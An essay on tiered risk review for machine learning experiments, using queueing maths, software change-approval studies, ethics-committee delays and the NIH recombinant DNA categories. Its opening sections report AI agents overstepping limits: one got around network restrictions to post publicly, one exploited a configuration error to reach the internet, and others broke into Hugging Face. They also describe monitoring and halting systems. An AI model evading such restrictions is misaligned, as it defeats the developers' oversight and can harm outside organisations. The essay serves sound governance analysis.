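# Tiered and Low-Friction Risk Review for Machine Learning Research

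## Why risk review and fast experimentation conflict

Risk review means that someone besides the researcher checks what harm an experiment could cause. Medicine and biology have long used committees for this. An institutional review board (IRB) examines research on human subjects before it begins and can refuse it or demand changes, and an institutional biosafety committee examines laboratory work with engineered genetic material and the organisms that carry it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, now need something similar because some of their experiments can do damage long before any product goes on sale. A few weeks of committee review add little to a clinical trial, which takes months to plan and often years to run, but they would greatly slow a machine learning researcher, who may finish an experiment in a morning and choose the next from its result.

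### What counts as an experiment

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run sets the weights by showing the model examples, or by scoring its attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning), and adjusting the weights a little each time. A fine-tune continues training an existing model on a smaller, narrower dataset. In an ablation, the researcher removes or changes one component and trains again to see how much it mattered. An evaluation measures what the model can do without changing its weights. Researchers increasingly evaluate models as agents, giving them tools and a goal and letting them take a long series of actions without a person directing each one.

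The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, illustrates the pace of experimentation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how one of the company's unreleased models, working on the contest as an internal test, found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Other contestants saw the result and built on it. Six later record-setting submissions, ranging from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, all cite it. Nobody could have described the last of these experiments to a reviewer before seeing the results of the earlier ones.

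Experiments also vary widely in size. An ablation on a small model can occupy one processor for an hour, while a frontier training run, which produces one of a company's most capable models, can occupy many thousands of processors for months. Risk depends on more than size. The model that speedrun contestants train is tiny and no danger to anyone, but in OpenAI's test the agent running the experiment caused trouble. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the agent got around the restrictions on its network access and posted there. A reviewer who looked only at the small model being trained would have readily approved the experiment.

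### How harm arises before release

That posting was a mild case of unsafe agent behaviour during testing. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company discovered it through limited, monitored internal use, then paused access to the model while it built new tests and safeguards. In September 2026, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models reached real organisations during evaluations.

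Some experiments are risky because they deliberately elicit dangerous behavior. To find out whether a model could break into computer networks, researchers have to try to get it to do so, and safeguards that make it refuse would hide what it can do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, this is why the OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards. Safety researchers also train models to deceive so that they can test methods of catching deception. Refusing all such work would also be risky, because the developer would not know what its models can do.

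Experiments can also leak model weights or private data. Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can run the model outside its developer's controls, and the developer cannot recall the copy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, detailed logging and approval by several people among the protections for unreleased weights. An experiment that moves weights or private data to a less protected machine adds this risk, whatever its scientific purpose. The speedrun is a small example of how little a quick response helps after a leak. OpenAI promptly closed the public posting, but other contestants already had the method.

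A review that comes only before public release misses all of this. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that frontier developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. OpenAI argues that research calls for tighter controls, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), relays its reasons. Research models have not finished the safety training and review that a release requires. Researchers sometimes use them in larger configurations than any customer would, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid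 flow. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

### Who checks, and at what moment

Large companies, especially banks, commonly divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors maintains. The first line is the teams that do the work and own the risks it creates; at an AI developer, these are the research teams. The second line is a risk function that sets rules for those teams and challenges their judgment. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. Responsibility is divided because the person who understands an experiment best is usually also the person who most wants to run it. To bring risk review closer to the research, some organisations place an embedded reviewer in the research team, a risk specialist who works there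 but reports to the second line. Others rely on a safety champion, a researcher who takes on risk duties alongside normal work and so remains in the first line.

Risk review can happen at four points. One is prior approval, where an experiment can't start until a reviewer agrees to it. Only prior approval can prevent harm in the first minute of an experiment, but it delays harmless experiments along with dangerous ones, and the reviewer has only a description to judge. A reviewer of OpenAI's speedrun test, for example, would have read in the plan that results go to Slack.

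Notice at start lets the researcher begin an experiment as soon as they have reported it, and review follows. The researcher loses only the time it takes to fill in the report. The reviewer gets a record of what is running and a chance to intervene early, though a short experiment may finish before they can act.

Monitoring during the run checks what the experiment actually does. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output, and that can halt the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 日本時事新聞, it works whether or not the researcher's own program has a stop function. But the decision itself can be slow. In the September incident, monitors caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes after that, but the work stopped only two and a half hours later. Monitoring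 one action at a time can also miss problems. OpenAI found that a long-running agent can take steps that each look acceptable but add up to something nobody would have approved. The same could plausibly happen with a series of small experiments that are each cleared separately.

Auditing an experiment after it has run doesn't delay the researcher. An audit can't undo a leak, but it can show whether researchers described their experiments truthfully. It also gives them a reason to be truthful, since any of them might have to account for an experiment later.

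Low-friction review mostly consists of matching experiments to these moments. Suppose a developer sorts its experiments into tiers, each with a level of review that fits its level of risk. The lowest tier contains every fine-tune of an old, weak model on public data with no network access. These fine-tunes form a pre-approved class, a defined kind of experiment that may run without individual approval as long as certain facts, called validity conditions, remain true. One validity condition is a limit on the model's capability. The researcher self-certifies by recording a statement that the experiment falls within the class. Before the computing cluster runs the job, its software may perform an admission check, which automatically tests part of that statement. If the researcher later swaps in a stronger model, that change is a trigger for escalation, and the experiment moves to a higher tier,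 where it may need prior approval. Some months later, a reviewer conducts a sampling audit by picking a share of the self-certified experiments and comparing what happened with what the researchers certified.

Experiments need this kind of sorting because slowing all of them would also slow safety work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it conducted smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. If each of these smaller experiments had needed a committee's approval, the evidence for deciding about the largest run would have been delayed too. But being an evaluation is not a good enough reason to exempt an experiment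 from review, since the break-in at Hugging Face began in one.

### What AI developers have made public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 18, 2026 is the most detailed recent statement about the research stage. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use the model for real work, with access to the internet and company systems) and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several functions, may examine the judgments made at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

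During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it believes nobody can yet count on a model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. Frontier models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models keep testing the barriers by trying to get through them. Before a model leaves isolation for internal deployment, the company tests its alignment and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Employees who then use the coding tool Codex must generally also use a feature that assesses risky-looking actions and sends them back to the user. This feature sorts an agent's individual actions by risk, but it is not used to decide which experiments may start.

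The safety reviews happen between stages, so an experiment that stays within the research stage never goes through one. OpenAI's other documents add requirements inside that stage, but only for the most capable models and the largest runs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board committee oversees the decisions. The rule took practical effect on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a first model as Critical because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argues that developers should have to produce structured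 safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A full safety case, meaning a complete evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, remained an aspiration, and the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, sorts models into tiers by what they can do, so a trivial experiment and a hazardous one on the same model would fall in the same tier. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model may be approved "for continued development and internal use", and OpenAI records the justification along with foreseeable conditions under which it might stop holding. These are in effect validity conditions for a whole model. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal deployment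 only in some cases.

None of these documents explains how OpenAI sorts and approves ordinary experiments, and no other AI developer appears to have published such a scheme. Outsiders cannot learn whether a researcher needs approval to fine-tune an unreleased model, what would trigger a review, how long a decision takes, or how often reviewers refuse. Internal rules may well exist, and access permissions probably do some of the sorting, since researchers without access to the strongest models' weights cannot run the riskiest experiments on them. But outsiders cannot judge how well these controls work or how much they slow research.

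California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI do not fill the gap. They require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, but such reports are again most naturally organised by model. Maheshwari and colleagues, whose guide covers all three, advise that reporting can generally concentrate on the most capable or riskiest internal model. Outside assessors might see more. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI models, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of "employee level" access, but the pilot's access appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety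 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

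## What a review costs and when it is worth the delay

AI developers have not published figures on how long reviews delay research, so the best available guide is simple mathematics, plus evidence from software companies and hospitals that have measured their own delays. The mathematics explains why a review team can keep up comfortably one month and be a week behind the next, with only a few more requests.

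### Why approval queues grow suddenly

Suppose one reviewer handles requests in the order they arrive. In an average week, *a* requests arrive and the reviewer can finish *m*. Requests arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. The simplest model of this in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is the M/M/1 queue. It holds an average of *a*/(*m* − *a*) requests, counting the one under review. Dividing by *a* gives the average time from a request's arrival to the end of its review, 1/(*m* − *a*) weeks. These formulas hold only when *a* is smaller than *m*; otherwise the backlog grows without limit.

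Take m = 100 and a working week of 40 hours, so that the average review takes 24 minutes.

| Requests per week | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 48 minutes |
| 80 | 80% | 2 hours |
| 90 | 90% | half a working day |
| 95 | 95% | 1 working day |
| 99 | 99% | 1 working week |

Going from 90 requests to 99 adds 10% to the work and makes the wait ten times as long. With 90 requests, the reviewer has four spare hours a week to clear the backlog from busy days, compared with 24 minutes at 99. An idle hour on Tuesday also can't be saved for a rush on Thursday.

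Conversely, raising m from 100 to 110 would cut the wait at 99 requests from a week to less than half a day. Exempting 80% of the 99 requests would leave about 20, and the average wait would fall to half an hour, most of it the review itself. That last figure is too low, since the exempted requests would presumably be the easy ones. But even if each remaining request took three times as long to review as the old average, researchers would wait only about three hours.

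Real waits are often longer than this model predicts. Researchers may send in requests in bursts before a conference deadline, and AI agents that launch experiments could raise *a* very quickly. A committee that meets once a month adds a wait even when it has no backlog. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses. Approval took longer where each staff member handled more protocols (the written plans for studies). Pre-meeting paperwork went faster where committees met more often, which the paper calls a "queuing effect".

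Reviews by other bodies, such as biosafety committees, mattered even more. At two campuses, half the trials needed three or more of these reviews, and the median approval took 85 days. At the other three, only 15% of trials needed that many, and the median was 58 days. An AI developer that sent each experiment separately to its security, privacy and legal teams could expect similar delays.

### A break-even rule

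A developer can compare the harm it expects a review to prevent with what the review costs. Prior approval is worth requiring when

p × d × L > c + w × v

Here p is the chance that the experiment causes harm, d is the share of that harm review prevents, and L is the size of the loss. On the other side, c is the cost of the reviewer's time, w is the delay in days, and v is the cost of each day of delay.

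Suppose an experiment could cause a $10 million loss and review would prevent half of it. The reviewer costs $500 and delaying the experiment for three days costs $1,000 a day, for a total of $3,500. Dividing that by $5 million gives 0.0007, so prior approval pays if the experiment has more than about a one in 1,400 chance of causing the loss. The chance would probably be well below that for fine-tuning an old, small model on public data. It could easily be higher for testing an agent with reduced safeguards and a possible route to the internet.

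The loss from a day's delay, v, depends on what else the researcher can do while waiting. Someone with a second project may lose little, but someone who chooses each experiment based on the last result loses a lot, because waiting three working days before each of 20 experiments adds up to twelve weeks.

The delay, w, depends on how many other experiments need approval. In the queue above, with 90 requests a week, a new request waits half a day. Each additional weekly request also delays the others, raising the total waiting time by about five working days. At $1,000 a day, sending one more experiment to review costs about $5,500 in total, but the cost to its own researcher is only $1,000. A developer that applied the rule to one experiment at a time would ignore the delay to other experiments and require too many approvals.

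Of these numbers, I would trust d least. Half is a generous guess for many committees. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 protocol reviews by 20 IRB panels. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. If review prevents only 5% of the expected loss, the chance of harm in the example has to exceed 0.007 before approval is worth the delay. Also, d should count only the losses that prior approval prevents and other safeguards would not. If monitoring would have stopped most of the same accidents, only the rest count.

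The rule works poorly when the loss is catastrophic. If L is $1 trillion, the break-even chance falls to seven in a billion. Nobody can tell whether an experiment's risk is above or below that, so the answer depends on whose guess is used. A cautious reviewer would send nearly everything to prior approval, the queue would grow, and the dangerous experiments would get less attention. Expected values also make most sense for losses that a company can absorb and average out over many experiments, and a catastrophe may leave no later experiments. Much of the loss would fall on outsiders, so a developer that counted only its own losses would review too little.

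Often p is unknown, and a clean record helps less than it seems to. If n independent experiments of the same kind have all gone well, the most one can say with 95% confidence is that the chance of harm is below roughly 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.0007 would take about 4,300 accident-free experiments similar to the next one, and the trillion-dollar case would take over 400 million. A developer facing that kind of loss does better to base the decision on facts it can check, such as what the model can do and whether it can reach the internet.

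### What software companies have learned about outside approval

Software companies face a similar choice thousands of times a year. Many require a change advisory board (CAB), a committee from outside the team that wrote the code, to approve significant changes before they go live. DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and run software, has used surveys to study whether such approval helps.

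An early report in the series, Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), drew on more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. Teams that needed outside approval released software less often and more slowly. They recovered from failures no faster and had only negligibly fewer failed changes. Teams whose members reviewed each other's changes performed better.

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), based on almost 1,000 respondents, sorted organisations into performance groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. Respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data supported one explanation of how approval could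 backfire, which is that teams bundle more changes into each release when releases are slow, and large bundles are riskier. A machine learning researcher facing a three-day wait might likewise put five changes into one request, or try to avoid review.

Respondents who knew the steps for getting a change approved and expected to complete them promptly were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

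These correlations come from surveys that asked people about practices and results at a single moment, so they cannot establish that the boards caused the poor performance. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after things go wrong. If organisations with fragile systems are the ones that set up boards, a board could prevent many failures and its organisation would still look no better than average. Part of the 2.6 figure is also true almost by definition, because time spent waiting for approval counts towards how long a change takes to go live. DORA also recruited through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on, so it mostly reached organisations already familiar with the practices it recommends.

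Other evidence also casts doubt on sending every change to a board. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management is associated with more reliable systems, but that referring every change to a change advisory board is not associated with better reliability or fewer failures. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, examined financial firms' technology changes in 2019. The firms' boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the FCA thought the boards might be acting more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. A high approval rate is weak evidence that a board is useless,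 though, because the prospect of review may make teams prepare carefully.

IT departments already have a way to keep routine work away from these boards. IT service management, the discipline of running a company's computer systems, divides changes into standard, normal and emergency changes. A standard change is a low-risk, well-understood task with a written procedure, such as installing a routine update. Someone with authority assesses and approves the procedure once, in advance. Staff then follow it and log each use, without asking again unless the procedure changes. A normal change gets its own assessment and approval, and an emergency change goes through a faster version of that process.

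One review can cover many uses, which lowers the cost of each. If the $3,500 review in the earlier example covered 200 experiments, it would cost $17.50 per experiment, but a mistake in the review would also apply to all 200. Lower-risk changes can also cause most incidents when there are enough of them. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports from the same FCA review that 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. But major changes accounted for only about 2,600 of the more than 13,767 incidents. Roughly four-fifths came from other changes, so a developer that exempts routine experiments still needs some way to notice when they go wrong.

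Two differences limit how much of this applies to machine learning. First, a standard change repeats a known procedure, while a researcher usually runs an experiment because its result is unknown. The setting (the model, the type of data and the network access) can still stay the same from one experiment to the next. Second, software teams can usually undo a bad change, which is one reason they can manage without outside approval, but a developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights. The DORA findings are a good argument against committee approval for small experiments whose damage would be easy to repair, though they provide little evidence about the few experiments that could do permanent harm.

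DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by colleagues together with automated tests, and early detection of high-risk changes so that they get extra scrutiny. It also warns against putting every change through the same process.

### How slow and inconsistent ethics committees are

Medical research has better measurements of delay. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* (Taylor, Serpico and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 55 IRB directors. On average, approval took 40.3 days for studies that needed the full board and 20.1 days for those that got expedited review, a lighter process for lower-risk studies. Deciding that a study was exempt took an average of 11.7 days. A low-friction system could cause the same kind of delay if researchers have to wait for someone to confirm that they can skip review.

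Preparing the request can take longer than the review. Patel, Stevens and Puga (*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 2013) followed one study at 14 sites, where researchers took an average of 45 days to submit it and the boards took 14 days to approve it. The rule's w should include preparation time if filling out the form delays the researcher.

Delays also vary widely for the same study. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked the approval of an observational brain injury study, in which researchers recorded patients' outcomes without assigning treatments. The median wait was 114 days, with a range of 1 to 535. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports on two protocols that went to 34 boards. The final vote took from 0 to 130 days, and no board objected to either study.

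Some of this delay is waste. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* describes a committee that took a median of 53 days, much longer than its neighbours, because it was repeating a scientific review that others had already done. It caught up after training and feedback. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, cites a project called Real-Time IRB that cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. Pearce is an advocate for the view that ethics delays cause more deaths than they prevent, and one of the critics he answers says there is no evidence that IRBs delay trials. These measurements make that critic's claim hard to sustain, but they don't show how many lives are at stake.

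Committees disagree about substance too. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same protocol to 12 British committees whose members did not know about the exercise. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions and enrol babies unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved it, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

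Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two similar exercises in England, in which the committees knew they were taking part. Fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or answers first, and six gave an unfavourable one. Together they raised 130 different themes, but only eight came up in more than half the committees. Twenty committees then reviewed a study of sleeping boxes for newborn babies and split 15 to five. The committees could not question the researchers as they normally would, which probably made them look harsher and less consistent than usual.

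A machine learning developer should expect the same problem if it tells several reviewers to use their judgment. Researchers would learn which reviewers are lenient, and a dangerous experiment could be approved because it happened to reach one of them. The delays are less likely to recur, because many ethics committees meet monthly and rely on members with other jobs, while an AI developer can pay people to review experiments full time.

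### When slow review is worth having

Taking more time over a review can improve the decision. In Gale and colleagues' exercise, nine of the 12 committees raised concerns about opt-out consent, and most of those nine approved the trial after an exchange with the researchers. Other committees got the researchers to soften a sentence that might have pressured parents into taking part. If the committees had given an instant yes or no, the researchers could not have explained their approach or corrected the sentence. The extra time is most useful for novel experiments, because no checklist yet covers what might go wrong with them.

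Fast review can also be careless. Taylor and colleagues found that 11 American institutions handled 822 COVID-19 protocols during the first months of the pandemic. The institutions exempted just over half and sent only 5% to a full board. Full-board review took an average of 15.8 days, far less than the usual 40. Sorting probably helped, but so did extra meetings, moving COVID-19 studies to the front of the queue, and a pause in most other in-person research. Taylor and colleagues could not tell whether the quality of review had suffered. They point out that a board may answer quickly because it took too little time, or slowly because the issues were hard. Caligiuri and colleagues did not try to measure quality either. The studies of delay therefore give good estimates of w but almost no estimates of d.

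Still, a request in a crowded queue spends most of its time waiting rather than being reviewed. In the example with 99 requests a week, a researcher waits a week for a 24-minute review. Exempting the easy 80% would let the reviewer spend over an hour on each remaining request and still answer the same day. If a hard case then needs two weeks of argument and outside advice, the reviewer can take that time without delaying harmless experiments.

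## The NIH tiers for recombinant DNA experiments

Biologists have sorted genetic experiments into tiers for fifty years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, sets the rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA, often from different species, so that a living cell can copy the result. A researcher may start some experiments without telling anyone and must report others on the day the work begins. The rest need approval from a local committee, and a few also need approval from NIH.

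### From Asilomar to the present rules

In February 1975, scientists, lawyers and officials met at Asilomar in California to discuss whether moving genes between species could create new diseases. Because nobody knew, they drafted voluntary precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk. NIH had formed an advisory committee on recombinant DNA the year before. In 1976 that committee published guidelines requiring NIH-funded institutions to set up biosafety committees, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Members of Congress later introduced several bills to regulate the research. None passed, partly because the guidelines were succeeding, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*. The guidelines therefore bind institutions only as a condition of funding, but an institution that accepts NIH funding must apply them to all its recombinant DNA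 research, whoever pays for it.

The first rules were cautious, and NIH gradually loosened them. By the end of the 1970s, tests had shown that *Escherichia coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a gut bacterium, survives poorly outside the laboratory and is very hard to turn into a dangerous germ. Many experiments with K-12 now need no registration. The current guidelines, issued in April (NIH 2024), list some of the other steps. At first, NIH let researchers clone foot-and-mouth disease virus (copy its genes inside bacteria) only at Plum Island, a government laboratory off the coast of New York. It later let Genentech, a company near San Francisco, work on clones of parts of the virus at the lowest level of containment.

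NIH also stopped approving gene therapy trials one at a time. It had limited an early trial, for children and adults born without a working immune system, to ten patients. NIH (2018) proposed narrowing its rules to biosafety, and the agency streamlined its oversight of gene therapy in 2019. Local committees and the drug regulator now approve these trials.

### The six categories

Section III of the guidelines divides experiments into six categories, with the strictest first.

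| Category | Who must approve | When work may start | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III-A | NIH director and local committee | After approval | Making the bacterium that causes chlamydia resistant to tetracycline |
| III-B | NIH's Office of Science Policy and local committee | After approval | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin |
| III-C | Local committee at the trial site, plus any regulators | After approval | Putting a missing gene into a patient's immune cells |
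| III-D | Local committee | After approval | Adding a gene to dengue virus |
| III-E | Local committee, which may decide later | When the researcher files a notice | Creating a modified mouse that needs only the lowest containment |
| III-F | Nobody | At any time | Cloning a yeast gene in a small flask of K-12 |

Category III-A covers only one type of experiment, which is giving a microbe resistance to a drug when the microbe is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make a disease harder to control. NIH must publish the proposal and allow at least 15 days for public comment. In 2007 the NIH director let Daniel Rockey and Walter Stamm move a tetracycline resistance gene from a pig pathogen into a related human pathogen. The approval covered only those two researchers, so another researcher, Harlan Caldwell, needed separate approval for a similar experiment in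 2010. Under the present rules, the Office of Science Policy can approve an experiment itself if it finds no substantive difference from one that the director has already approved.

Under III-B, researchers need NIH's approval to clone any toxin that would kill half of a group of animals at a dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. NIH has already approved, as a class, the cloning in *E. coli* K-12 of toxins up to a thousand times weaker than this threshold.

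Most of a local committee's work falls under III-D. The researcher submits a signed form that lists the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequence, the host organism and the carrier that brings the DNA into it, any foreign protein that the host will make, and the containment conditions. For III-E experiments, the researcher submits the same form but only has to notify the committee when the experiment starts.

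III-E is also the default for any experiment that no other tier covers. This is strange because, taken literally, the rule would let a researcher start a new kind of experiment at the lowest containment just by filing a form. Under another clause, committees may not authorise experiments that the guidelines do not explicitly cover until NIH has set the containment. A third lists III-E among the work that needs approval before it starts. The clauses are hard to reconcile, and a careful researcher would ask first. An AI developer would do better to assign unlisted experiments to a higher tier.

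Some boundaries between tiers are fractions of a virus's genome. A researcher growing cells in a dish can generally add less than half of the genome without registering. A researcher who adds between half and two-thirds must file a notice, provided the cells contain nothing that would supply the missing parts. Above two-thirds, NIH no longer presumes the virus is defective, and infectious viruses need prior approval. These fractions are crude proxies for danger, but a researcher can apply them quickly and a committee can check the answer.

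### Risk groups, containment and the local committee

NIH sorts microbes into four risk groups by how they affect healthy adults. Risk Group 1 microbes are not associated with disease. Risk Group 2 microbes, such as dengue virus, cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable or preventable. Risk Group 3 microbes, such as yellow fever virus, cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable or preventable. Risk Group 4 microbes, such as Ebola virus, are likely to cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment or vaccine.

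Containment has its own scale, from Biosafety Level 1, an ordinary laboratory with standard practices, to Level 4, the most restrictive. Work on a Risk Group 2 microbe usually happens at Level 2, but the two numbers can differ. For example, NIH recommends a higher level when researchers put dengue virus into animals, and a weakened strain may qualify for a lower one. If an organism combines sequences from several sources, the researcher should assume at first that each sequence will work as it did in its original host. An influenza virus with one or more genes from the 1918 pandemic strain needs an enhanced form of Level 3.

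The researcher leading the project makes the first classification, though NIH concedes that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process". For categories III-A to III-E, the local committee then independently assesses the containment and checks the facilities, the procedures, and the training and expertise of the staff. The committee must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community, and members cannot vote on their own projects. An institution working at Level 3 or 4 must also appoint a biological safety officer, who sits on the committee and inspects laboratories.

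If a project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding for that project and for other recombinant DNA research at the same institution. Or it can require the institution to get NIH's approval before starting any recombinant DNA project, which would take away the lighter tiers from everyone there. One careless laboratory could therefore slow down the other laboratories there, which gives them a reason to care about how it classifies its work. An AI developer could likewise require a team that misdescribes an experiment to get approval before starting new ones.

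### How an experiment moves up

Suppose a researcher wants to produce a harmless yeast enzyme and clones its gene in a one-litre flask of E. coli K-12, using a standard carrier. The experiment is exempt under Appendix C of the guidelines, so the researcher files nothing.

The enzyme turns out to be useful, so the researcher moves the same bacteria to a 20-litre tank. The exemption does not cover large-scale work, such as growing more than 10 litres of culture. The experiment is now in III-D, and the committee must approve it and decide on the containment before the work starts. The institution also needs a biological safety officer. The organism is no more dangerous, but a spill could be much larger.

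Suppose the researcher keeps the one-litre flask but replaces the yeast gene with one from the tuberculosis bacterium. The exemption doesn't cover DNA from Risk Groups 3 and 4, so this experiment also needs the committee's prior approval. It would normally run at Level 2, though the committee may lower that to Level 1. A harmless gene from *Salmonella*, which is in Risk Group 2, would still be exempt. DNA from Ebola virus would require Level 4 unless the researcher had shown that the bacteria contained only a permanently defective fraction of the virus. If the new gene encoded botulinum toxin, the experiment would fall under III-B and need NIH's approval too.

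Researchers can easily check all of these triggers. But the committee has no file on exempt work, so nobody else would necessarily notice if it no longer qualified for the exemption. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* partly addresses this problem by requiring researchers to register even exempt experiments.

### How NIH adds exemptions and changes tiers

Appendix C lists the classes of experiment that NIH exempts because they pose no significant risk to health or the environment. One exemption covers breeding modified mice and rats. Both parents must be suitable for Level 1 containment, neither may carry certain viral sequences, and the researcher must not expect the offspring to have more than half of a foreign virus's genome. A laboratory that meets these conditions can breed new strains without asking its committee.

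Adding or changing an exemption is a "major action", as is approving an individual III-A experiment. For either, the NIH director must give the public and other federal agencies a chance to comment, then publish the decision with responses to the comments. The Office of Science Policy can take "minor actions" without that procedure, such as moving a microbe to another risk group or setting the containment for a kind of experiment that the guidelines do not mention. It notifies the chairs of local committees instead. NIH can therefore respond quickly to a newly recognised danger, but takes longer to exempt a whole class of experiments.

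Even small changes to the NIH Guidelines can be slow. The most recent amendment set minimum containment for gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows. It also moved West Nile virus to Risk Group 2, mainly to match another federal manual (UMBC, *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines*, 2024). NIH proposed the amendment on August 10, 2023, took comments for 62 days and put it into force almost fourteen months after proposing it, on September 30, 2024. In 1994, NIH was still dealing with two appendices it had published for comment in August 1987 (NIH, 1994). The current edition lists 28 amendments since the 1994 version, but only two took effect after 2016.

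### How well the system works

There is little good evidence on compliance. No published study appears to have measured how often researchers put experiments in the wrong category. Exempt experiments would be especially hard to count because most leave no record with a committee.

Counts of laboratory accidents mix recombinant organisms with natural ones. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, report 928 events from 2016 to 2022 under Canada's mandatory reporting system, including 361 confirmed exposures. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, of which 69.3% involved procedural errors by staff. A committee that puts an experiment in the right tier may still be unable to prevent later accidents, such as needlestick injuries.

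The true number of accidents is unknown. Most countries do not require laboratories to report infections, according to *The Biosafety Research Road Map*. Most known cases are American, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* suggests this is because the United States does so much of the research and lets people request government records. Fifty years without a known recombinant epidemic would also be weak evidence that the tiers prevented one, since the danger may have been smaller than people feared in 1975. It would be better evidence that NIH could relax the rules safely.

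NIH's follow-up can be brief. Judicial Watch (2022), a campaign group, obtained incident reports that institutions had sent to NIH. In one reply from 2020, NIH told the Mayo Clinic that the clinic's response to an incident appeared appropriate and that it needed no more information. NIH may well have been right, but an outsider cannot tell from the reply.

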